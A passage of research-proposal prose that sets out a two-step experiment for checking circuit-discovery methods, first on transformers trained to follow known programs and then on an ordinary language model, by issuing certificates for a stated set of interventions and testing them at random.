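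A good first experiment would use transformers whose circuits are already known. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* they use networks trained to follow known programs. The two-team test suggested earlier for alignment maps could be run on these networks, with backup routes added to some. The team that didn't know the circuits would collect candidate circuits with several discovery methods, issue certificates for a stated set of interventions, and test them at random. The known circuits would then show why any certificates failed.

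The next step would be to repeat this on an ordinary language model, using candidates from many separate searches and random interventions, including some on parts of the model that every candidate leaves out. If the certificates held about as often as they did for the known circuits, engineers could use them for that set of interventions without deciding which candidate was right. If they often failed where all the candidates agreed, the discovery methods would all be missing something that more searches of the same kind wouldn't find.
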